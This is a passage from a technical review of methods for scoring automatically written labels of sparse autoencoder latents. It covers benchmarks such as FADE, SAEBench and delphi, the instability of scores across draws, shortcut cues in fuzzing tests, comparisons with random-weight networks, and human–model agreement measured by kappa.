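The most direct test would compare each label with a known right answer, but nobody has the right answers for a real language model's latents. *FIND* (2023) instead uses functions whose structure its designers already know. An interpreter chooses inputs, such as the names of countries, observes the outputs, and writes a description of the function. The benchmark compares this description with others or uses it to predict the function's behaviour. *FIND* concluded that language models alone were unlikely to automate such work reliably, but it tested the models of 2023, and current ones are far more capable. A more serious limitation is that artificial functions may be tidier than latents, so an interpreter that describes them well won't necessarily label latents well.

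*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) scores the interpretability of autoencoders rather than individual labels. It uses pairs of contrasting stories instead of a language-model judge, and its results have a rank correlation above 0.7 with SAEBench's.

The table compares these with OpenAI's neuron release, FADE, and delphi, the open-source pipeline from EleutherAI that includes detection and fuzzing.

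| Benchmark or toolkit | What it holds fixed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's neuron release | The neurons of GPT-2 XL, with labels and simulation scores from GPT-4 | About 1,000 of 307,200 labels score at least 0.8 |
| delphi | The scoring procedures, while the user chooses the latents, texts and models | Median detection of 0.74 for a large Gemma 2 9B dictionary |
| FIND | Functions with known structure | Language models of 2023 could not do the task reliably |
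| SAEBench | The texts, the windows, the explainer and the scorer | Larger dictionaries have higher label scores but mostly separate concepts less well |
| CE-Bench | Pairs of contrasting stories | Broad agreement with SAEBench without a language-model judge |
| FADE | Four scores, while the user supplies the latents and labels | A mismatch can come from the label or from the latent |

Delphi and FADE leave many settings to the user, so two papers that both report "detection scores from delphi" may have used different texts and scorers. Their scores are comparable only if the settings match.

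FADE is the most useful of these for finding out why a label fails. Besides purity and faithfulness, it measures clarity and responsiveness. Clarity is how well the latent's activations separate texts that the evaluating model wrote to fit the label from ordinary texts. Responsiveness is how well they separate natural texts that the evaluating model rated as matching the label from those it rated as not matching. Both scores equal |2 × AUROC − 1|, so chance is about 0 and perfect separation is 1.

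Puri and colleagues describe a latent that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labelled "belt". Texts written about belts don't activate it, so clarity is low. Natural texts that activate it do mention belts, so responsiveness and purity are high. These scores suggest that the latent is coherent and only needs a more precise label. Another latent has a label that correctly describes its main concept, but its purity is low because it is also strongly active on unrelated texts. The team attributes this to the latent being polysemantic.

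Low purity can also come from a label that is too narrow, so the diagnosis is less certain than these examples suggest. If latent 7,041 is labelled "numbered step-by-step instructions", the leases and chart rankings that activate it count as unrelated texts and lower its purity. Changing the label to "numbered lists" would raise purity without changing the latent. The latent itself is the likely problem only if several reasonable labels all have low purity.

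The scores also show weaknesses in simulation. Among Llama 3.1 8B neurons with existing labels, the 10% with the highest simulation scores were barely better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Surprisingly, labels for the *Gemma Scope* dictionary with about 65,000 latents scored lower on all four measures than labels for the one with 16,000, with clarity falling from 0.57 to 0.46.

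This seems to contradict SAEBench and the results of Paulo and colleagues, who found higher detection scores for a dictionary of 131,000 latents (0.74) than for one of 16,000 (0.70). The studies used different autoencoders and layers, but their tests also differed in difficulty. A rough label for a very specific latent is usually good enough for detection when the inactive texts are random. Clarity is stricter, because a text written from the label has to activate the latent. Puri and colleagues suggest that finer latents are harder for the explainer to describe precisely. A researcher could therefore report that labels get better or worse with dictionary size, depending on the test.

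Other researchers have started to use these measures. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes a structured language for labels in place of free text, reimplements all four.

### Harder negatives

Scoring labels against random inactive texts lets over-broad labels pass, as does giving the explainer such texts for contrast. Paulo and colleagues propose replacing the random texts with hard negatives, which are texts that activate a neighbouring latent but not the one being tested.

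A detection test for the earlier latent for the programming language Dart might have 100 active texts and 100 inactive ones. If the inactive texts are chosen at random and two of them contain code, the label "programming code" leads to two mistakes and scores 198/200, or 0.99. If the inactive texts all come from a neighbouring latent for JavaScript, the same label fits every text, and its score falls to 0.50. The label "Dart code" would score close to 1 in both cases. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a significant fraction of labels can't distinguish between very similar latents.

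A scorer can fail on hard negatives even when the label is reasonable. Karvonen and colleagues describe how absorption could leave a latent for words that start with "S" active on only 95% of those words, with other latents covering an arbitrary 5%. Texts that activate those other latents would be hard negatives, and a scorer given the label "words starting with S" would wrongly predict that the original latent is active on them. No short label would fix this, because the missing words have nothing else in common.

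For a taxonomy, the most useful hard negatives come from a different category than the one being tested. A label that confuses Dart with JavaScript still places the latent in "code generation", but one that confuses instructions with leases can move it from "formatting" to "instruction following". To test whether latent 7,041 belongs under "instruction following", a researcher should therefore include numbered lists that contain no instructions.

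### Using different models to write and test labels

If the same language model writes and scores the labels, a vague label may score well but mislead a reader. For example, the model might label a latent about databases "technical terms" and then, when scoring, tend to interpret that phrase as database vocabulary. Using a different model to score the labels reduces this risk, though two models trained on similar text may still interpret some vague labels in the same way.

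SAEBench uses GPT-4o mini both to write labels and to evaluate them, and Paulo and colleagues mostly use Llama 3.1 70B for both. FADE lets researchers change the explainer while keeping the evaluator the same. With GPT-4o mini as evaluator, labels from GPT-4o scored 0.61 for clarity and 0.73 for purity, compared with 0.58 and 0.70 for GPT-4o mini's own labels and 0.39 and 0.35 for labels from the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Any bias GPT-4o mini has towards its own labels was therefore too small to place them above those of the stronger GPT-4o.

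The choice of scorer also affects the result. Paulo and colleagues had three models score the same set of labels. The median fuzzing score was 0.76 with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 70B as scorer, but 0.70 with Llama 8B. Simulation scores ranged from 0.26 with Llama 8B to 0.33 with Claude. A weak scorer makes good labels look worse, so a score is hard to interpret unless the paper names both the scorer and the explainer.

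### Scoring a latent without a label

A low score from any of these tests could mean a bad label or an incoherent latent. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tests the latent's coherence without using a label. In its intruder test, a person or a language model sees five short texts and tries to pick the one that doesn't activate the latent. The other four do activate it, and their active tokens are highlighted. The intruder activates other latents, and random tokens in it are highlighted so that the highlighting doesn't give it away. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

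The four active texts come from the same decile of activation, and the score is the average accuracy over all ten deciles. The researchers did the test themselves for 105 latents from SmolLM2 135M and found the intruder 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and only about one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents closely followed the human ones, but Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, so this test also needs a capable model.

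Their cheaper alternative, example embedding, uses a small embedding model in place of a language model. It takes one active and one inactive text and measures how much closer each is to other texts of its own kind than to texts of the opposite kind. The score is an AUROC, with chance at 0.5. The table shows how strongly the label-free scores correlate with fuzzing and detection:

| Score without a label | Correlation with fuzzing | Correlation with detection |
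|---|---|---|
| Intruder test, people | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Intruder test, language model | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Example embedding, after fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Example embedding, before fine-tuning | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Highlighting probably explains much of this pattern. The intruder test and fuzzing both show which tokens are active, while detection doesn't. Before Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned it, the embedding model apparently couldn't use the highlights, and its scores were closer to the detection scores. They fine-tuned it only on latents with fuzzing and detection scores above 0.7, which may also have brought its scores closer to the fuzzing scores.

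Intruder-test scores correlate strongly with fuzzing scores, so much of a label's fuzzing score reflects the latent rather than the label's wording. If a latent scores 90% on the intruder test but its label does badly on fuzzing, the texts that activate the latent have something in common that the label missed, and a new label is worth trying. If both scores are low, rewriting the label is unlikely to help, and the latent should probably stay out of the taxonomy.

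The intruder test can also reveal latents whose meaning changes with activation strength. In one variation, all five texts activate the latent, but the intruder comes from a different decile of activation strength. If a latent represented one concept that is either present or absent, texts from different deciles would look alike and accuracy would stay near chance (20%). Llama 3.1 70B reached 51% when four texts came from the top decile and the intruder from the bottom one. Paulo and Belrose take this as evidence that most latents do not represent a single on/off concept. It is another reason not to categorise a latent from its top texts alone.

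A label-free score measures only whether the texts belong together, which limits its use for a taxonomy. A latent for the word "step" could easily pass the intruder test, but that would not show whether the latent belongs under "instruction following".

### No standard score for categories

All of these methods score either a free-text label or the latent itself. In their 2025 survey, Feldhus and Kopf group evaluations into five kinds: predicting activations, testing inputs, testing effects on output, comparing meanings and asking people. None of the methods they list measures whether a labelled latent was put in the right category. They do call for a benchmark with agreed "gold" descriptions for a set of model components. Annotators could build on it by adding agreed categories for the same components.

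SAEBench's sparse-probing metric comes closest, but it works in the opposite direction, from categories to latents. It starts with texts already categorised by, for example, profession, programming language or news topic, and finds the latents whose average activation differs most between one category and the rest. A simple classifier then predicts the category from those latents alone. The same data could partly check a taxonomy. If the latents filed under "code generation" can't distinguish source code from other text, the filing is suspect. But these datasets cover topics, languages and sentiment, and have no examples marked "instruction following" or "reasoning".

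## Do the scores measure the label or the test?

A label's score depends not only on the label but also on which texts are in the test, how the pipeline marks them, and whether the latent responds to something easy to describe. Since 2025, researchers have tried to separate these influences. One team changed the test but kept the same latents, one researcher left out the label, and two teams replaced part of a network with random numbers.

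### One label, five scores

One latent in Pythia-160M is active on algebra. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a team at ETH Zürich labelled it five times, each time from a different random sample of its texts. The labels were nearly identical, all similar to "algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Since the label hardly changed, the differences in score must come mostly from the texts used to test it.

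The team ran this kind of comparison on autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, usually with about 250 latents. Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

- the corpus (the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia or source code from GitHub)
- the random draw (five samples of ten texts, each from a latent's top 100)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
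- the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases)

To measure how well a latent's scores agree across such changes, they used the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance from stable differences between latents, and σ²_within is the variance between scores of the same latent. If the first is 0.03 and the second is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which the team counts as good. An ICC below 0.5 is poor. An estimate can be slightly negative when scores of the same latent differ at least as much as scores of different latents.

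In each cell, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B:

| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

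Except for fuzzing, the scores mostly stay the same when a label is reworded, so the scorer does seem to respond to what the label means. Detection scores are also fairly stable when the explainer changes. But no score is reliable across random draws, and most papers draw only once and never mention it.

The low agreement between corpora is harder to interpret. A latent for assembly code should behave differently on Wikipedia, and a score that changes for this reason isn't noisy. But agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both largely general web text.

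Some of the instability probably comes from this set-up. Here the simulator predicts one number per text, whereas in OpenAI's original method it predicts an activation for every token. The average scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 for Apertus. The two models have no latents in common, yet their averages rise and fall together across the draws. Something about how each draw was built, perhaps a shared random seed, must have moved nearly every score in the same direction. The ICC used for draws counts such a shift as disagreement among the scores for the same latent.

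The detection test uses ten active and ten inactive texts, so one wrong answer moves the score by 0.05. The standard deviation between latents in the draw experiment was only 0.05 to 0.06, so a single mistake can move a latent from average to well above or below it. Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, barely better than guessing, while Paulo and colleagues reported medians above 0.7 for other models. The team concludes that nobody should rely on fuzzing alone, but this version of the test may be what is unreliable.

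### Stable averages, unstable rankings

Average detection scores on Pythia were between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws. These stable averages don't show that the scores of individual latents are repeatable, because some can rise while others fall. If three latents score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 in one draw and 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 in the next, the average is 0.7 both times, even though the first latent has gone from the best score to tied for the worst.

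The team measured this with top-k Jaccard lift. Let A and B be the sets of k highest-scoring latents in two runs. Their Jaccard overlap is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two random sets of k latents out of N have an overlap of about k / (2N − k), and the lift is the observed overlap divided by this chance overlap. With 250 latents and k = 10, chance overlap is 10/490, or about 0.02. Two top-ten sets that share one latent have an overlap of 1/19 and a lift of 2.6. If they share all ten, the lift is 49.

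The lift for detection on Pythia was 42.9 across paraphrases, which corresponds to about nine shared latents out of ten, and 2.1 across random draws. The lift for simulation across draws was 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus, so two top tens usually had no latents in common. The shift in averages doesn't affect this result, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking.

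Even detection scores, which have a good ICC across explainers, had a lift of only 2.6 on Pythia, with about one in ten of the top latents shared between explainers. Ties may be partly responsible, since a test with 20 texts has few possible scores and many latents can tie for the top. Still, anyone who picks the "ten most interpretable latents" for closer study is likely to get a different ten with a different explainer.

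Scores can also stay stable when the label changes. One Apertus latent received four quite different labels from the four corpora: headings and titles, physical properties of objects, attribution of statements, and assembly code. Its detection scores stayed between 0.60 and 0.65, and its simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82. A taxonomy could put this latent under "formatting", "science", "citation" or "code generation", depending on the corpus, and the scores wouldn't show the problem. Comparing the labels automatically wouldn't show it either, because their average similarity under a text-embedding model was 0.84, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

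Papers often use label scores to argue that one autoencoder design is better than another. The ETH team therefore compared how much of the variance in scores came from pipeline choices and how much from the design, using three designs for each model. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 50% of the variance, the corpus for 38% and the design for 2%. (The paper's text gives 59% for the draw and under 7% for the design, but in both cases the design accounts for much less of the variance than the draw.) The design's largest share was 15%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 46%.

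These percentages depend on what the team chose to compare. Corpora that range from encyclopedia articles to source code will differ more than three autoencoders trained on the same model. The team also calls its estimates approximate. The more useful finding is that differences between designs were small and inconsistent. The largest difference on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, between two designs scored by simulation, but the same two designs differed by 0.01 when scored by fuzzing.

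Metrics for evaluating the autoencoders themselves can also be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the metrics in SAEBench, partly by rerunning them on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. Two of them, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed badly enough that Chanin advises against using them. The others were noisier than researchers had assumed.

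*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes a stability check for label scores. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times, changing only one factor, and calculates the ICC and the top-k lift. The paper recommends changing the random draw, because this takes few resources and the draw is often the least stable factor. If the ICC is below 0.5 or the lift is below 2, it advises against comparing the scores with another paper's. None of the four scores meets this standard across draws on either model.

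The accompanying checklist asks every paper to report:

- the corpus, with its size and subject matter
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

The scorer should be on this list too, since a weaker one lowers the scores of the same labels.

### Passing the test without the label

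In a fuzzing test, the scorer should need the label to judge whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Chen checked whether this is true of the fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, using 1,001 runs for 500 random latents from GPT-2 small. Answering "yes" if the token in the centre of the excerpt is marked, and "no" otherwise, gets nearly every answer right without the label or the text.

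Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of active examples accepted and the share of inactive ones rejected, so guessing gives 0.5. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979. The language models that had scored these runs, mostly Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 0.838 when given the label.

Two steps together create the cue. Neuronpedia centres its 17-token active excerpts on the strongest activation. The pipeline then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the maximum, so the centre token is always marked. Inactive excerpts have no activations to mark, so the pipeline picks positions at random. But it resets the random-number generator to the same seed each time, so the marks land in the same places in every inactive excerpt, and almost never in the centre.

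A second cue is the number of marks. The pipeline marks as many tokens in each inactive excerpt as are active in an average active excerpt. Active excerpts get fewer marks because their weakly active tokens go unmarked. In the GPT-2 runs, inactive excerpts averaged 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9. A rule based only on the number of marks scored 0.969.

The centre rule's result is less certain because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version produced the runs. If the marks in inactive excerpts were really at independent random positions, 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would cover the centre about 21% of the time, and the centre rule would wrongly accept those excerpts. Chen puts its balanced accuracy in that case at 0.880, and its lead over the language models is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). The counting rule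 doesn't depend on where the marks fall, because it uses only their number, which follows from the stored activations.

Other pipelines have different cues. Neuronpedia's newer, longer excerpts for Gemma 2 2B aren't centred, and the centre rule scores only 0.552 on them. But the inactive excerpts have about 20 marks and the active ones about 9, so counting marks scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the stored scorers. The current version of delphi doesn't centre its 32-token excerpts by default either, but it always marks the 25th token of an inactive excerpt, so answering "yes" when that token is unmarked scores 0.978. SAEBench shows its excerpts without marks, so these rules can't be applied to it.

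Delphi has another flaw that affects detection as well as fuzzing. It uses the same seed to choose examples for the explainer and for the test, so 10 of the 50 test examples for every latent were also used to write the label. Chen didn't measure the effect. If a label were right on 95% of the examples it was written from and 75% of new ones, it would score 79%, four points too high.

Simulation scores can be misleading for a similar reason. OpenAI pooled all the tokens from a neuron's strongest texts and from random texts, then calculated a single correlation r. This correlation has two parts:

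r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

The first part measures how well the scorer distinguishes tokens within the same text, and the second measures how well it distinguishes active texts from inactive ones. r_w is the correlation after subtracting each text's average, and r_b is the correlation between those averages. η² is the share of the variation in true activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A scorer that predicted each text's average activation for every token in that text would have r_w = 0, r_b = 1 and η̂ = 1, for a score of η.

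On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, η averaged 0.288, while the published scores from GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest texts first, and predicting activity on every token of those five texts and nowhere else scores 0.227. GPT-4 never saw this order, so its scores don't come from exploiting it. But a pooled score of 0.2 could come from predicting which tokens activate the neuron, from recognising the right kind of text, or from both.

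### Did the shortcut affect the results?

A rule can pass the test without using the label, but the language models probably weren't relying on that rule, since they scored well below it. For the first 50 latents, Chen also looked at the cases where the centre rule gives the wrong answer, though there were only 16 per scorer. All three scorers rejected the five inactive excerpts with a marked centre, and each accepted at least nine of the eleven active excerpts without one. They seem to have followed the label rather than the centre mark. The number of marks may still have influenced them, because their accuracy was somewhat higher on latents where counting marks works well.

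Chen preregistered a test of whether centring excerpts on the peak activation changes which latents score best, fixing the decision rule in advance. The test compared simulation scores for 49 latents on Neuronpedia's centred excerpts and on 64-token excerpts cut at random positions. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among preset answers instead of writing text. Its scores on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.73. Its scores on the centred excerpts had a correlation of 0.51 with those of a rule that always predicts activity at the centre. The scores were therefore related to the peak's position, but the test did not show that this position changes the ranking of the latents.

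With 49 latents and one scorer, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. When Chen ran it on artificial rankings, it detected an effect only once position made up about 60% of the mixture. The size of the scores did change, with Jev averaging 0.478 on the centred excerpts and 0.331 on the others. Scores were lower on the others for 44 of the 49 latents, although the two sets also differed in length and in their share of inactive texts.

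The same experiment gives the best evidence that labels matter. On the randomly cut excerpts, Jev scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 when each latent got another latent's label. The best fixed-position rule scored 0.015. Of Jev's 0.331, 0.285 came from distinguishing tokens within a text. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with the wrong ones.

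Chen proposes a repair for each cue:

- Cut excerpts at random positions, so that the strongest token can be anywhere. An earlier attempt joined four centred excerpts into a longer text, which only moved the cue to four new places.
- Give inactive excerpts marks that follow the same pattern as those in active ones.
- Report the within-text part of a simulation score separately.
- Publish the best score that a rule can get without the label, next to the scorer's own.

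A bound on balanced accuracy justifies the repair for marks. Any rule based only on the marks scores at most ½(1 + TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between how often a set of mark patterns occurs in active and in inactive excerpts. If each pattern is equally common in both, TV is 0 and no such rule can beat 0.5. Chen derived this repair but didn't build or test it.

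Chen also compared several labels for the same latent to see which was best. The 49 latents had 105 labels on Neuronpedia, and Jev scored them all. When Chen split a set of about ten texts in half, the top-scoring label differed between the halves for roughly a quarter to a third of latents. A pipeline that writes several labels and keeps the top-scoring one therefore needs more than ten test texts per latent, or it will often pick a label that scored highest by chance.

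### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

A good score on a well-built test shows that the label predicts when the latent is active, but it might not be evidence of anything the language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In some copies, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same average and spread as the original weights. Other copies kept the original token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) or used the weights Pythia had before training.

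Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested labels for 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the larger models, fuzzing scores for the randomised copies were close to those for the trained model, and detection scores showed a similar pattern. As a control, the team replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that a repeated word had a different input each time, and scores fell nearly to chance.

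The control suggests that random networks do well because of single-word latents, like those in Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model. Even with random weights, a network treats the same word in much the same way each time. Heap and colleagues measured how concentrated a latent's activation is with its entropy:

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. With logarithms to base 2, a latent active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised ones it tended to be lower, and it didn't rise in the same way. The trained 6.9-billion-parameter model also had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had high-scoring labels, which was the clearest difference between the two.

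This matters for a taxonomy because labels for single-word latents can sound like abilities. One latent in a randomised Pythia was active on the word "tasks" in its strongest examples. Its label refers to tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished, "often in a professional or organizational context". A language model could easily classify this latent as "planning" or "instruction following", although the randomised network can't write a sentence.

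Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores don't show autoencoders finding anything extra in trained models, not that there is nothing extra to find. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that label scores did separate the two for a one-layer model. Earlier work on chess-playing models also found that autoencoders recover much more meaningful structure after training. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because individual words already correspond to concepts, and most are rare.

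According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers replied online that the results were valid but partly explained by the labelling pipeline. The objection is plausible, though this summary of it is second-hand. Fuzzing and detection reward any label that predicts when a latent is active, and "the word 'tasks'" predicts this very well. A score that rewarded abstraction might separate the models. Harder negatives alone probably wouldn't, since an accurate single-word label would pass those too.

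### Random directions in a trained network

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, keeping the trained language model and fixing part of the autoencoder at random values. In one version, each latent's decoder direction stayed random while the encoder learned. In another, the encoder weights stayed random, so training could change only the activation threshold and the decoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could learn but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

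GPT-4o mini wrote a label for each of 200 latents per autoencoder, then tried to use the label to pick out the 50 texts that activated the latent from a set of 100. For one common design on Gemma 2 2B, the average score was 0.90 with full training and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version. Labels for latents in the soft-frozen and random-encoder versions included "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". The partly random autoencoders also came close to the fully trained ones on several tests that don't use labels. With the decoder fixed at random, the single best latent for a topic identified that topic with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as after full training.

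The near-match in label scores is less surprising than it sounds, because directions kept near their random starting points can still change a lot in training. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction that training favours. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen version also had a fully trainable encoder, the part that decides when a latent is active. When the encoder was fixed at random, the scores no longer matched, and only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, though that is still far more than zero.

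In its other experiment, the team trained four designs of autoencoder on artificial vectors of 100 numbers, each made by combining a few of 3,200 fixed directions. Because the team knew these directions, it could check how many each design recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. If real autoencoders behave the same way, a capability that the model rarely uses may have no latent of its own, however well the other latents' labels score.

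Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They suggest using the partly frozen versions as a minimum standard for new designs. Knowing which latents beat the baseline would be more informative than knowing whether the average does, but they mainly report average scores.

### Filtering latents by score

Dropping latents with low-scoring labels before counting categories removes some wrong labels from the table, but filtering on an unreliable score also adds errors.

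Suppose a researcher scores 1,000 latents by detection and keeps the best 200. If the scores follow a bell curve and their correlation between two random draws is 0.18, which is the ICC for Pythia, only about 55 of those latents would also be in the top 200 on the second draw. Chance alone would give 40, and a correlation of 0.85 would give about 140. At 0.18, the category counts might look similar for both draws, but they would describe largely different latents.

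Larger tests help. If one draw has reliability R, the average of m independent draws has reliability

R_m = mR / (1 + (m − 1)R)

If one draw has a reliability of 0.18, averaging five draws raises it to 0.5 and averaging fourteen raises it to 0.75. The ETH team's detection test used 20 texts per latent. Paulo and colleagues used 200, roughly equivalent to ten draws, which would give a reliability of about 0.69. Detection scores from a large test may therefore be reliable enough for a rough filter. Averaging does little for the simulation scores in the ETH study, where R is about zero.

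A fixed cut-off is risky when two models are scored separately. In the ETH team's five draws for Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.52 in one and 0.08 in another. A cut-off of 0.4 would keep about 69% of latents in the first draw and 7% in the second, given the spread of scores in each. If a researcher scored the older model with one draw and the newer model with the other, the table would list about ten times as many capabilities for one as for the other, even if their latents were identical. Both models need the same test texts, or at least the same sampling procedure repeated several times.

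Drawing a larger sample doesn't correct for a filter that favours some categories. Heap and colleagues found that labels scored better when a latent was active on fewer different tokens, though the effect was weaker in trained models than in randomised ones. Filtering by score will therefore tend to keep latents for particular words and drop those for broader patterns. Suppose "code generation" and "instruction following" have 100 latents each. Code has many distinctive keywords, so 80 of its labels might pass. Instructions are worded in many different ways, so only 50 of theirs might. The published table would then show 80 latents against 50, entirely because of the filter.

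The easiest precaution is to publish the counts before and after filtering. If a category's share changes a lot, its latents are either poorly labelled or hard to test, and reading a sample of the rejected ones should show which. A more demanding check is to repeat the whole procedure, including filtering and categorisation, on a copy of the model with random weights. If the trained model has 60 latents under "instruction following" and the random copy has 25, a good part of the original count may reflect the words in the corpus rather than anything the model learned to do.

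## Do people agree with the categories a language model assigns?

Comparing the model with a random copy can show that a category contains too many latents, but not which ones are misplaced. To find those, researchers have people sort some of the same latents and compare their answers with the language model's. Published agreement ranges from poor to good, partly because researchers measure it differently and partly because some annotators had already seen the language model's answer.

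### Cohen's kappa

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) used DeepSeek V3 to classify the Neuronpedia labels of latents in two *Gemma Scope* dictionaries as "alignment-related" or not, a category that includes ethics, deception and refusal to answer. One of the researchers classified a random sample of 300 labels from each dictionary without seeing the model's classifications. For Gemma 2 2B, the researcher's classifications matched the model's on 254 of the 300 labels (84.7%).

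This is less impressive than it sounds. The researcher said yes to only 51 labels, so a model that always answered no would have agreed on 249, or 83%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of easy agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator's yes answers were spread at random over the labels. The researcher said yes to 17% of labels and DeepSeek to 16.3%. By chance, both would say yes to 0.17 × 0.163 of the labels (2.8%) and no to 0.83 × 0.837 (69.4%), so p_e is 0.722. Kappa is then (0.847 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722), or 0.45. It would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On a widely used scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

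In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) made a similar comparison while looking for latents that control personality traits in a model's output. Qwen3-235B-Thinking and a panel of three psychologists separately judged 723 candidate latents by reading what the model wrote with each one strengthened or weakened. The table gives both studies' results, with kappas calculated from their counts.

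| Question | Latents | People said yes | Model said yes | Both said yes | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment-related? (Gemma 2 2B) | 300 | 51 | 49 | 27 | 84.7% | 0.45 |
| Style-related? (Gemma 2 2B) | 300 | 94 | 74 | 69 | 90.0% | 0.75 |
| Alignment-related? (Gemma 2 9B) | 300 | 38 | 51 | 27 | 88.3% | 0.54 |
| Style-related? (Gemma 2 9B) | 300 | 67 | 28 | 23 | 83.7% | 0.41 |
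| Controls a personality trait? | 723 | 138 | 286 | 103 | 69.8% | 0.31 |

In the first row, the two totals are nearly equal (51 and 49), but only 27 latents are in both. In the last two rows, the totals differ by more than a factor of two, in opposite directions. The style rows also show that a category with a good kappa in one dictionary may not have one in another, since DeepSeek used the same definitions for both dictionaries.

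Zhang and colleagues emphasise that Qwen accepted 103 of the 138 latents that the psychologists accepted, or 74.6%. But Qwen also accepted 183 that the psychologists had rejected, although it was prompted to answer no when unsure.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked annotations of AI research agents' work. They agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067 because they marked nearly everything as correct, which put chance agreement at about 92%. The sample contained too few errors to test whether the experts could recognise the same ones. Sampling equal numbers from each category avoids this problem, though the results then need reweighting to represent the whole dictionary.

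The 97.3% agreement between people and GPT-5-mini in *C²R* needs similar caution. GPT-5-mini's average accuracy on this kind of test was about 0.92, and two annotators who are each right on 92% of texts would agree on about 85% even if their mistakes were unrelated. The correlation between the human and GPT-5-mini scores for each latent is a stricter measure. It was 0.74, though it ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three annotators.

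### Five types of latent

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, used latents to study why language models predict brain activity in people listening to stories. GPT-4 saw the 20 tokens that most strongly activated each latent, with a few words of context, and chose one of five categories:

- semantic, for tokens that share a meaning
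- syntactic, for tokens with the same grammatical role
- lexical, for tokens with a similar surface form, such as the ending "-ment"
- prediction, for latents that track how uncertain the model is about the next token
- other, for latents with no consistent pattern

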